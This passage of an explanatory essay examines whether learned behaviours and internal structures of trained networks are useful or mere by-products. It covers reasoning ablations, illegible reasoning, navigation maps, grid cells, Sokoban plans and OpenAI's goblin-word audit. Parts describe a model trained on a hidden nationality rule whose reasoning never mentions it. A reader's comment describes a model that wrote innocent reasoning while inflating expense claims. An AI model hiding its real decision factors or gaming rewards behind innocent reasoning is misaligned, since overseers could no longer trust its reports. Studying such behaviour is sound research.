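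A language model's written reasoning, by contrast, looks useful but may not be. The loan model mentioned earlier comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to approve every Canadian applicant and reject every American. After about 150 training steps, its recommendations matched this hidden rule 99.5 per cent of the time, but its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor.

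*Vestigial reasoning in RL* predicted that the model no longer needed its reasoning to give similar answers. Arditi tested this by making the model begin its response with the recommendation, which then fitted the rule 73.6 per cent of the time. With a new prompt that didn't ask for reasoning, it fitted 81.3 per cent of the time. The essay concludes that the model can work out the recommendation internally "most of the time".

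The model's accuracy should be compared with the 50 per cent that random answers would achieve, since the study drew the two nationalities with equal probability. If the model reliably gets some share of the applications right and answers the rest at random, half of the random answers will also be right, so that share is twice its accuracy minus one. The share is 99 per cent with reasoning, but without it only 47 per cent under the original prompt and 63 per cent under the new one. The model can therefore do a good deal without its reasoning, but less than its raw accuracy suggests.

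The essay attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format, which is probably right for part of it. The model wrote no reasoning under either prompt, so the 7.7-point difference between them must come from the wording. But the model had never trained with the new prompt either, and it still scored 18.2 points lower than usual with it. Those points could come from the format or the missing reasoning.

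Another experiment in *Do models say what they learn?* suggests that the model's reasoning affects its recommendations. The researchers took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning didn't mention nationality. They changed the applicant's nationality, kept the reasoning word for word and let the model make a new recommendation. If the model had decided directly from the application, every recommendation should have flipped, but about 85 per cent stayed the same.

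Nationality seems to affect the recommendation mainly by changing the tone of the reasoning. One 65-year-old applicant spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model called this a minor concern when he was described as Canadian, but wrote that the risk of default was relatively high when he was described as American. The model normally appears to base its recommendation on this reasoning. When there is no reasoning, nationality appears to affect the recommendation directly, but more weakly. An ablation can therefore make a behaviour look less important than it normally is, because it measures what the agent can do without the behaviour.

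By the end of training, favourable reasoning nearly always went with a Canadian applicant. The swap made the two conflict, so it shows which one the model follows in that case, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, but not how much each contributes when they agree.

A reader's comment on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes a possibly clearer example of useless reasoning. The reader rewarded a model for getting more money from expense claims but penalised it for openly planning to lie. The model wrote innocent reasoning but still inflated the claims, and it kept inflating them when the reader scrambled or deleted the reasoning. The comment is informal and includes no figures. The reader also tried, without success, to create a task that required planning and got past the penalty.

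Longer tasks may fall in between. In reply to another comment, the essayist suggests that a model might be able to do a twenty-line proof in four leaps of five lines each and still write out all twenty lines. Deleting the whole proof would ruin the answer, even though the model didn't need most of the lines. An experimenter would have to delete a few lines at a time to find out which ones it needed.

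### Whether a length penalty would remove useless reasoning

One commenter objects that penalising length would remove most useless reasoning, at least in a model rewarded only for outcomes and tested on familiar inputs. On this view, DeepSeek's R1 reasons at great length because its training had no length penalty.

The essay largely agrees, and the policy gradient supports this objection because a length penalty gives idle text a negative advantage. The essay predicts that the loan model would eventually write nothing before its recommendation. The objection therefore limits how often useless reasoning should occur, but it doesn't explain away the cases where it does.

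The author advises against a penalty because it would also give the model an incentive to pack useful reasoning into fewer words, possibly in a form that people can't read. The author also thinks investigators can still learn from reasoning that has no current use, much as biologists learn from fossils.

### Losses caused by the test itself

The loan experiment shows the main difficulty with ablation. Removing a behaviour often puts an agent in a situation it never met in training, and it may do badly for that reason alone. The warehouse robot coped when someone forced it to turn tightly where the pallet used to be. A less adaptable robot might leave the corner closer to the shelves than it had ever been, hit one and lose parcels, which would make its useless wide turn look valuable.

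This error mostly makes a behaviour look more useful than it is, since an unfamiliar situation seldom improves an agent's performance. A drop in performance after an ablation may come from the test, but if performance doesn't drop, the agent probably didn't need the behaviour. That conclusion can still be wrong if something else in the agent took over, like the direct link in the loan model, or if the test left out the situation in which the behaviour matters. For example, an engineer who disabled the robot's pause and tested it on an empty floor would find no loss.

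An experimenter can keep the format of a model's written reasoning and change only the content, for example by replacing the words with filler such as a row of dots of the same length. A language model computes something for every token it reads, so filler preserves the extra computation but removes the words. If accuracy holds up, the model needed at most the extra computation. If accuracy falls, the result is ambiguous, because the unfamiliar dots could have caused the drop. A paraphrase looks more like ordinary reasoning. It keeps the meaning but changes the exact wording, so a drop in accuracy would suggest that the model relied on something in the wording that an ordinary reader would miss.

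Brief retraining lets the agent get used to the change. Arditi could have trained the loan model for a few more steps in which it answered immediately. If the format caused the remaining loss, accuracy should quickly return to about 99.5 per cent. But the extra training might teach the model the rule again, since it needed only about 150 steps to learn it the first time. The base model should therefore be given the same retraining for comparison. If the loan model recovered in 10 steps and the base model took 100, the loan model must already have had most of the necessary knowledge.

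Experiments that disable a network's internal parts need similar care. In a later study of the Sokoban agent, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) erased what certain parts had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute their activity from the latest picture. This kept the activity closer to what occurs in training. They also compared equal-sized groups of parts, because removing more parts tends to do more damage whatever their function.

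### Models that learn without reasoning

A more thorough control is to train a second model without the behaviour from the start. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), after measuring how much a model's answers depended on its reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 puzzle tasks, rewarding the final answer.

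To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after its first token, then after its second, and so on, and made the model answer each time. Let p(k) be the probability of the model's original answer after the first k tokens, and let T be the full length. The score is

causal importance = average over k of JS(p(k), p(T)),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The score is zero if the answer is equally likely at every cut, and high if it becomes likely only near the end.

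Training raised accuracy but often made the reasoning less important. The score fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that such reasoning may be an explanation after the fact or an incidental by-product of training. A score near zero is hard to attribute to the model's unfamiliarity with being cut off mid-sentence, since that should change its answers and raise the score. However, the score is an average over all the cuts, so it would still be low if the one useful line came at the very beginning of a long text, where nearly every cut would leave it in place.

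The second set of models, which had the same training except that they had to answer immediately, helps with this problem. Yu and colleagues also measured whether another language model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. On tasks where the reasoning scored low on both this measure and importance, the models that reasoned ended up 5.3 percentage points less accurate, on average, than the ones that didn't. On tasks where it scored high on at least one, they were 18 points more accurate. Because the comparison involves two different models, it can't prove that the first one ignored its reasoning, but together with the low importance scores, it makes this likely.

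Reasoning could have helped on some of the tasks where the model didn't use it. The researchers chose eight tasks where causal importance was near zero and, before reinforcement learning, trained the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 examples, causal importance rose to about 0.4, from 0.05 without any. Accuracy levelled off at about 30 per cent without examples and reached between 50 and 63 per cent with the larger sets of examples. The model had apparently been writing reasoning that didn't help, and reward for correct answers hadn't led it to write anything better.

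Yu and colleagues also added causal importance to the reward. The model came to depend more on its reasoning, while its accuracy stayed about the same. If a model that uses its reasoning and one that doesn't can be equally accurate, a reward for correct answers does little to favour either.

### Which parts of the reasoning help

Forcing a model to answer early is always somewhat artificial. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* by resampling. They give a model the first part of one of its own solutions and let it continue as usual 128 times. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer estimates the "potential" of that first part. If adding the next paragraph of the solution raises the potential from 0.2 to 0.6, that paragraph made success much more likely than what the model would typically have written in its place.

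They applied this to problems from the 2024 AIME competition that each model solved only some of the time. The table gives the share of correct solutions that showed each pattern. Only the two Qwen3 models had special training in long reasoning.

| Model | Fairly steady rise in potential | Rise only near the end | Sharp rise | Sharp fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 0% | 36% | 18% |
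| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 10% | 55% | 41% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 17% | 5% | 37% | 40% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 15% | 6% | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 14% | 62% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 20% | 40% | 5% |

A sharp rise in the chance of a correct answer often came from an insight. In one solution, Qwen2.5-7B raised its chances by identifying a symmetry in the problem and later finding the root of a cubic equation. An earlier attempt to use an inequality that didn't work for this problem had lowered them. Other rises were harder to understand, such as one after simple arithmetic. A rise only near the end usually meant a guess. Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long solution that never improved its chances, then gave the correct answer of 80 while stating that its reasoning didn't support it.

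So even successful solutions often contain harmful passages. Bachmann and colleagues also built solutions by sampling several candidates for each passage and keeping the one with the highest potential. The potential of these solutions rose much more steadily on the way to the correct answer, so the wrong turns weren't needed to reach it.

The figures can mislead because they cover only solutions that succeeded. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem, and will solve it only if its next sentence contains the key idea. If the idea appears, the potential jumps to 100 per cent, and otherwise it drops to zero. The average is still 20 per cent, but anyone who looks only at the correct solutions will see a large rise every time. A rise therefore shows where success was decided, but not how well the model would have done without reasoning.

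Resampling can also miss essential steps. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a long multiplication may leave the potential unchanged because the model can reliably do it again. The model still has to do the multiplication, though. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a change in potential is the advantage of the added text, and an action that the agent always takes has zero advantage however useful it is. Forcing an early answer would show that the multiplication matters, so the two methods work best together.

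Bachmann and colleagues also gave the small Qwen3-0.6B the beginnings of solutions by stronger models. As little as 20 per cent of a solution let it solve problems that it couldn't solve before. Text from the larger Qwen3-32B worked, and so did text from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, though somewhat less well. If reasoning by one company's model helps another company's model, much of its value must lie in content that both can use rather than in a code private to one of them.

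### Reasoning that people can't read

Some models write reasoning that is much harder to interpret. When asked how many products a chemical reaction has, DeepSeek-R1 began with ordinary chemistry, then wrote strings of unrelated words in several languages before giving an answer. In a test of 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all the reasoning models except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text. DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1, almost never did, so R1 probably acquired this behaviour during reinforcement learning.

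QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, gave 36 per cent more incorrect answers when it had to rely on only the reasoning that came before its text became illegible, which suggests that the illegible text was not useless. If that text were a secret code that worked better than ordinary language, we would expect answers containing more of it to be right more often. But across 100 answers to each question, illegibility had almost no relation to accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.06. The analysis compared answers to the same question because models write more illegible text on harder questions, where they also make more mistakes.

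Besides the illegible words, the truncation removed any readable steps that came later and made the model answer sooner than usual. Some of the extra mistakes may have come from stopping early, and cutting off readable reasoning at the same length would show how many. If filler of the same length restored the accuracy, the model would have needed only the additional computation. A few useful words may also be scattered among the nonsense, and training may have strengthened both together. Deleting only the unrelated words would test this.

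## Maps, plans and other structures inside trained networks

By-products can be structures inside a network as well as behaviours. Suppose a clock hangs in view of the warehouse robot's camera, and the engineers find that they can read the time from the activity of the robot's network. The time has no effect on the robot's score or on anything the robot does. The activity contains a trace of the clock because the network processes whatever the camera captures.

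Researchers usually find such information with a probe, a small model that they train to predict something from a network's internal activity. A linear probe has a set of weights for each possible answer. It multiplies each number in the activity by a weight, adds the results, and picks the answer with the highest total. If it is accurate on new examples, the activity contains the information. But this shows only that the probe can read the information, and the network may never use it. A powerful probe may also work out much of the answer itself. Given only the raw camera image, it might learn to recognise the hands of the clock. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on the activity of an untrained network with random values, and check how much more accurate the probe is on the trained network.

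### Maps in the memory of agents that cannot see

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate digital copies of real houses without vision. Each agent received the coordinates of a goal, its own position and the direction it was facing, all relative to its starting point. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. It could detect a wall only when a forward step failed to move it as expected. The network kept its memory from step to step but started each new trip with none.

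An agent earned 2.5 points for stopping within 20 centimetres of the goal. For any other step, the reward was

(shortest walking distance to the goal before the step) − (the same distance after it) − 0.001.

This formula does not reward a map directly, but an agent could still earn more reward by using a map to avoid detours. The agent regains the distance it lost going into a dead end when it comes back out, and the step penalties for a detour of 101 steps, the average length in these houses, add up to only about 0.1 points. Discounting matters more, because with the discount factor of 0.99, a reward that comes 101 steps late is worth only 36 per cent as much.

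The agents reached the goal on 95.1 per cent of trips through unfamiliar houses. Their average path efficiency (the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the actual one, with failed trips counted as zero) was 62.9 per cent. A simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way had a path efficiency of only 46 per cent, even with a perfect hint about which way to turn at each wall.

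Wijmans and colleagues looked for maps by training a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory at the end of a trip. They scored each plan by dividing the area where it agreed with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the same paths. Some of each drawing reflected what the drawing network had learned about floor plans in general. When an agent had travelled beside one wall, for example, the drawing network tended to add a second wall parallel to the first, as in a corridor. But it could learn to do that with memories from either the trained agents or the untrained network, so the difference between the scores must come from what training had put into the agents' memory.

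The same method gave a different result for agents with a depth camera. Their plans scored 40.1 per cent, but plans from an untrained network's memory scored 42.9 per cent. On another measure, which gives equal weight to open and blocked areas, the trained agents scored higher, with 61.8 per cent against 53.1 per cent. A depth camera supplies so much information about the layout that some of it reaches the memory without training. Someone who tested only the trained agents would have found a fairly good map and might have concluded that reward produced it.

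Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether the blind agents' maps were useful. After an agent had completed a trip, they copied its final memory into a second agent, which they had trained to use such memories, and sent it from the same start to the same goal. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first. Second agents that started with an empty memory also did better than the first, partly because the researchers left out the trips on which the first agent had failed. The memory therefore accounted for only about 13 of the 22 points gained. Memories from an untrained network gave no benefit. With the first agent's memory, the second agent did equally well on the return trip, and it took shortcuts through places where the first had never been.

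This is strong evidence that the memory contains a usable map, but it doesn't show that the first agent used it. The second agent was specially trained to read the memory, so it is an elaborate probe. To test the first agent, Wijmans and colleagues limited its memory to its most recent steps. With a memory of one step it almost never reached the goal, and its performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps. Because this agent had never trained with a limited memory, they also trained agents with a fixed limit from the start. These did better than agents whose memory was limited only after training, but even with 256 steps, the longest limit that was practical to train, they didn't match an agent with unlimited memory. A long memory is therefore useful, but these tests don't show whether the map is what makes it useful.

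Some of what the map can do is probably a by-product. In training, every trip ended at the goal, and the agent never had to repeat a trip or find its way back, so the map's usefulness for those tasks never earned reward. Remembering walls and open space for the rest of the first trip could have earned reward, and the other uses came with that memory.

### Grid cells and the choice of what to predict

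Mammals' brains contain grid cells, which become active when the animal is at regularly spaced points that form a lattice of triangles. In 2018, Banino and colleagues reported similar units in an artificial network, in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. They had trained the network on path integration, which means working out one's position from one's own movements, by giving it the correct answers rather than rewards. According to Wijmans and colleagues, Banino and colleagues then trained a navigation agent that used this network, and the grid-like units helped it. A natural conclusion was that tracking one's position requires grid cells.

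*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested this by training more than 11,000 networks of many different designs on path integration. Most learned to locate themselves to within 10 centimetres in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network counted if just one unit scored high enough. The share would probably have been even lower in a fair sample of designs, because the researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before.

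Whether grid cells appeared depended mainly on how the network had to report its position. None appeared when it reported coordinates, or when each output was a simple bump, highest when the agent was at one spot and fading with distance. Banino and colleagues had used simple bumps together with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Schaeffer and colleagues found no grid cells in that design when they left out dropout, and cite another team's finding that the original patterns looked no different from smoothed noise. Clear grids required an output with a dip around the bump, made by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one.

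A theory that Schaeffer and colleagues draw on explains why the dip matters. It treats the activity of the network's units across the arena as a mixture of waves, and training strengthens some waves more than others. Let the narrow bump have height a and width 1, and the wide one height b and width 2. For outputs spread evenly over the floor, the theory implies that a wave of frequency k grows in proportion to

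S(k) = [a × exp(−k²/2) − 4b × exp(−2k²)]²,

where k = 0 means no pattern at all. With a simple bump (a = 1, b = 0), S is largest at k = 0, so no grid forms. If the two bumps have equal heights (a = b = 1), S is 9 at k = 0 and has only one other peak, of about 0.09, so again there is no grid. But if the wide bump is a quarter as high (a = 1, b = 0.25), the two have equal volumes and cancel at k = 0. S then peaks at k = 0.96, and the activity forms waves that repeat every 6.5 units.

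Several earlier papers described outputs made from bumps of equal height, but their code used a version close to the one with equal volumes. When Schaeffer and colleagues followed the written description, the grids disappeared. The calculation also explains their finding that the spacing of a grid depended on the width of the bumps. The programmer chooses that width, so the spacing wasn't a discovery about navigation.

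Even with the right outputs, networks often did not develop grid cells. In a dense search of the range where the theory allows grids, only one of 1,086 networks scored as well as the best earlier design. Two others with identical settings but different random starting points scored poorly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the outputs varied sizes and several bumps each, as in real brains, the networks still tracked their position well but had no grid cells.

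A later review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), is more favourable to the trained networks. It describes several models in which path integration leads to grid cells that share a spacing and orientation. In these models, requiring an efficient code for position is enough to produce hexagonal patterns, and path integration aligns their axes. The two accounts are compatible if grid cells are a solution to path integration combined with further requirements, and Schaeffer and colleagues suggest some that might be sufficient. But path integration alone doesn't require grid cells, since thousands of networks did it without them. Grid-like units also don't show that a network navigates, because Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found them in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space.

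Reporting only the successful runs can make an occasional structure look like a necessary one. If a structure turns up by chance in 2 per cent of training runs, a team that tries 100 combinations of settings and starting points has an 87 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the team publishes only that run, readers will think the task produced the structure. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers normally adjust a design until it gives an interesting result and then describe the final version. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (Kaznatcheev and Kording, 2022) describes the field as a population of algorithms that researchers vary, copy and select. Grid cells may have spread because researchers who wanted to see them selected for them. To judge such a result, readers need to know how many runs the team tried and which settings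 it chose after seeing the outcome.

### Plans in an agent that plays Sokoban

The circling Sokoban agent seemed to play better when it had time to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues looked for the plans themselves in a similar agent. This agent learned from reward and had no built-in model of the game or built-in search procedure. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

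The researchers guessed that the agent would represent two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right or never. The network keeps 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers, so a linear probe for one fact needs only 5 × 32 = 160 weights. Probes on these numbers predicted the facts far better than probes on the picture of the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes a piece was missing.

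The arrows also changed as the agent computed. Several paths grew at once, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. In some levels, an obvious but impossible route appeared first, and then a longer, workable one replaced it. Giving the agent extra time before its first move made the predictions more accurate. These results look like planning, but accurate predictions alone don't prove it. The warehouse robot always turns wide at the same corner, so a probe could predict that turn from the robot's position even if the network contained no plan.

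The interventions are better evidence. A probe's weights for an answer such as "never" form a list of 32 numbers, and adding that list to the activity for a square pushes the network towards representing that answer there. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route and normally took the short one. They added the list for "never" to squares on the short route, and the list for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. In other levels, they did the same with two routes for a box. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with lists from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

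| Layer changed | Agent takes long route: trained probe | Agent takes long route: untrained probe | Box takes long route: trained probe | Box takes long route: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The lists from untrained probes worked surprisingly often, though results varied widely from one set to another. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can drive the agent away from it. An experimenter who had tried only the trained probes would have overestimated how much the effect depended on the meaning of the lists. Even so, the lists from trained probes worked much more often, especially in the third layer. After an intervention, the probes also showed a new connected plan along the longer route, so the intervention seems to have changed the plan and not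 just the next move.

These results nearly establish a represented aim, because the agent represents where the boxes will go, and changing that representation changes where it pushes them. But they don't show that the plans earned reward. The interventions made the agent take longer routes, which shows that plans influence its actions but not that it would do worse without them. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of a benefit in copies of the agent from the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with more readable plans solved more additional levels when given extra time to think. However, plans also appear where they can't be useful, such as in levels from which the researchers had removed the agent's own figure.

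### Saphra's case for studying training history

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argues in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* that most research on the insides of networks starts too late, because it examines only the finished network and ignores how it developed. Without that history, she says, it is hard to distinguish "a pleasing story from a useful analysis". Gould and Lewontin made a similar complaint about biologists, but Saphra applies hers to structures that researchers have measured.

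In *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a September 2025 interview in Quanta Magazine, Saphra describes image-classifying networks in which some units respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. The networks perform better when researchers prevent these units from developing during training, even though the units look like exactly what the network needs. Saphra suggests that they may be vestigial, though the result doesn't show that they were ever useful.

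Switching off a unit in a finished network is also inconclusive. If performance in French collapses, the unit may be responsible for French, or other parts may simply have come to depend on its usual activity. Saphra recommends checking whether a structure and an ability appear at the same time in training, and whether, across many runs, networks with more of the structure are better at the task. Outsiders can seldom run either check on large models, because companies rarely release copies from partway through training or from more than one run.

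A record of training is also limited evidence, because two things can appear together when a third produced both. As with the horn and the passage, separating them takes an intervention, which here has to happen during training.

### Suppressing a structure while a network learns

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) carried out an intervention of this type on a version of BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words in text. The experiment shows how to test whether an ability depends on a structure, but because the model did not learn from reward, the result provides no direct evidence about what reward produces.

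BERT contains components called attention heads, which determine how much each word affects the processing of the others. During training, some heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, one head may connect a verb to its object, and another may connect an adjective to its noun. This specialisation developed abruptly in every run, and soon afterwards the model got much better at distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Most of this happened between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps.

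To find out whether the grammar depended on the pattern, Chen and colleagues changed what training minimised:

total loss = prediction error + λ × attention between grammatically related words.

A positive λ suppresses the pattern, and a negative one promotes it. Each condition had three models, measured after 100,000 training steps. The grammar test consists of pairs of sentences, so guessing would score 0.50.

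| Training condition | Prediction error (lower is better) | General language tests | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pattern promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Using a penalty to suppress the pattern throughout training made the model worse at grammar and removed the sudden improvement. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for complex grammar, though they acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it lost. The scores support a slightly weaker claim, because the suppressed model kept about 70 per cent of the normal model's advantage over guessing (0.17 out of 0.24). The penalty may also have interfered with other useful processing, since attention between related words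 presumably does more than support grammar.

However, promoting the pattern left the grammar score unchanged and made every other measure worse. Suppressing it briefly at the start slightly reduced the prediction error, though this advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think the pattern competes with another useful strategy, and that a short delay gives the other strategy time to develop. Models did worst when the researchers lifted the suppression at around 6,000 steps, just as the other strategy was taking hold.

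One of Saphra's recommended checks, comparing ordinary runs with different random starting points, found that models with more of the pattern were no better at language. That result alone would suggest the pattern is a by-product. But Chen and colleagues found signs that the pattern only has to reach a certain strength for the model's grammar to improve. If every ordinary run passes that point, further differences between runs would have no effect, which could explain the missing correlation. Comparing many runs can therefore miss a dependence that suppressing the pattern reveals.

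### Presence, use, necessity and recurrence

The studies answer different questions about the structures they found:

| Study and structure | How the network learned | Is it present? | Does the network use it? | Is it necessary? | Does it recur across runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wijmans and colleagues: maps | Reward | Yes in blind agents, unclear in sighted ones | A second agent can use it, and the first needs a long memory | Not tested | Yes, in five pairs of agents |
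| Schaeffer and colleagues: grid cells | Correct answers | In few networks | Not tested | No, most networks track position without them | Rarely, and only with particular designs |
| Bush and colleagues: plans | Reward | Yes | Yes, changing a plan changes the agent's actions | Not tested | One main agent, with supporting results from other designs |
| Chen and colleagues: grammatical attention | Predicting hidden words | Yes | Yes, according to earlier work that removed such heads | Partly, for grammar | Yes, in every normal run |

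The evidence about necessity comes entirely from networks that learned without reward. Reward could plausibly explain the maps and the plans, since both could help the agent earn more, but neither study prevented the structure from forming to see what the agent would lose. Researchers could do this with the blind agents by adding a penalty during training whenever a second network managed to draw the floor plan from an agent's memory. If the agents then reached fewer goals, the map would probably be necessary. The researchers would also need a comparison group with an equally strong penalty on some other information in the memory, because any such penalty might make navigation harder to learn. If the agents navigated just as well without a readable map, they might have stopped using one or stored it in a form that the second network couldn't read. The researchers could distinguish these possibilities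 by training a new network to draw the floor plan after the agents had finished learning.

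## Audits of habits in deployed language models

Investigators often learn of a habit in a deployed language model only after training has ended, when users complain about it. Retraining a large model with a different reward is usually too expensive, so they have to infer the habit's cause from the model's answers and whatever training records remain.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The fullest public account of such an investigation is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), about a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. It dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics because users found it oddly overfamiliar, though no test score had dropped and no training measurement had jumped. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues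 to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

A few months later, with GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common, and a second analysis traced most of them to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per answer as responses without that personality. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

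These figures alone don't show that training was responsible. Instructions to be playful might lead any model to mention goblins, and people who choose a Nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to search its reinforcement learning records and compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

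That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so it couldn't directly explain goblins in other answers. OpenAI tracked how often the two words appeared during training, with and without the instructions, and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings. It also searched the example answers it had used to train its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many that contained the words. The habit extended to "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

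OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex not to mention animals or creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

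### Reward, transfer and copying

If OpenAI's account is right, the habit had a different origin at each stage. Reward produced it under the Nerdy instructions, and it then spread by transfer to answers given without them. Later models acquired it by copying, because OpenAI trains new models partly on text that earlier ones wrote. This training step, called supervised fine-tuning, does not directly involve reward. A new model learns to mention goblins from the example answers, much as the warehouse robot learned its pauses from human drivers.

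Shared parameters would produce this parallel rise. Suppose training adds 1.1 to the network's score for "goblin", whether or not the instructions are present. For a rare word, this multiplies the probability by about exp(1.1), or 3, in both settings. If goblins appeared in 1 in 100 Nerdy answers and 1 in 10,000 others, they would rise to about 3 in 100 and 3 in 10,000. The overlap between the two settings would be close to 1, higher than the overlap between the robot's wet and dry floors. However, a second reward that favoured creature words in every setting would produce the same pattern. OpenAI reports that the Nerdy reward stood out, but doesn't report what the other rewards did.

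Copying is harder to assess because OpenAI doesn't say how it chose its examples or what share of them contained creatures. A model that only copies should mention goblins about as often as its examples do, so copying makes goblins more common in ordinary answers only if the examples contain more of them than ordinary answers do. Suppose goblins appear in 2 per cent of Nerdy answers and 0.02 per cent of others. If a tenth of the examples are Nerdy answers with the instructions taken out, goblins appear in 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.22 per cent, of the examples. A model that reproduces this mixture would mention goblins in ordinary answers about eleven times as often as before. Copying only high-scoring answers could have a similar effect.

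### What the audit left open

Outputs containing a particular word can score higher because of something else they have in common. A reward for playful style will favour playful outputs, and these probably contain more goblins, so the word may have spread as a by-product, like the robot's horn. In Sober's terms, the audit found selection *of* goblins. OpenAI's statement that it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures" suggests selection *for* them, but showing this would require comparing outputs that differ only in the creature. The post also omits the number of datasets and the size of the difference in score, and in almost a quarter of the datasets creature words brought no advantage.

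There is less evidence for the other senses of purpose. OpenAI could have used the Codex instruction as an ablation to measure current use, by comparing the quality of the code with and without it. It published a command that lets users remove the instruction, but reports no such comparison. OpenAI also describes a preference for certain metaphors, but it doesn't report signs of a represented aim, such as the models steering conversations towards goblins or finding other ways to mention them when prevented.

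Later events don't establish the causes either. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but that personality produced two-thirds of the mentions, so retiring it would have reduced them whatever had caused the habit. The further rise in GPT-5.5 may reflect copying, but the faulty reward may also have contributed, because the model's training began before OpenAI identified that reward. OpenAI reports no training run in which it removed only the reward. It also filtered the data, so a later model without goblins wouldn't show which change had worked.

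### Overused words and human raters

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University studied a similar habit without access to any company's reward records. They began with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, in which "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They listed 50 words that had become much more common for no obvious reason, then had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones. ChatGPT used 21 of the 50 words significantly more often than the human authors had.

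These 21 words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and other scientific abstracts than in abstracts written by ChatGPT. They weren't especially common in any regional variety of English either, although some commentators had suggested that "delve" came from raters who speak Nigerian English. It therefore seems unlikely that ChatGPT simply picked up its overuse of these words from human text, but the researchers couldn't check the text it had learned from.

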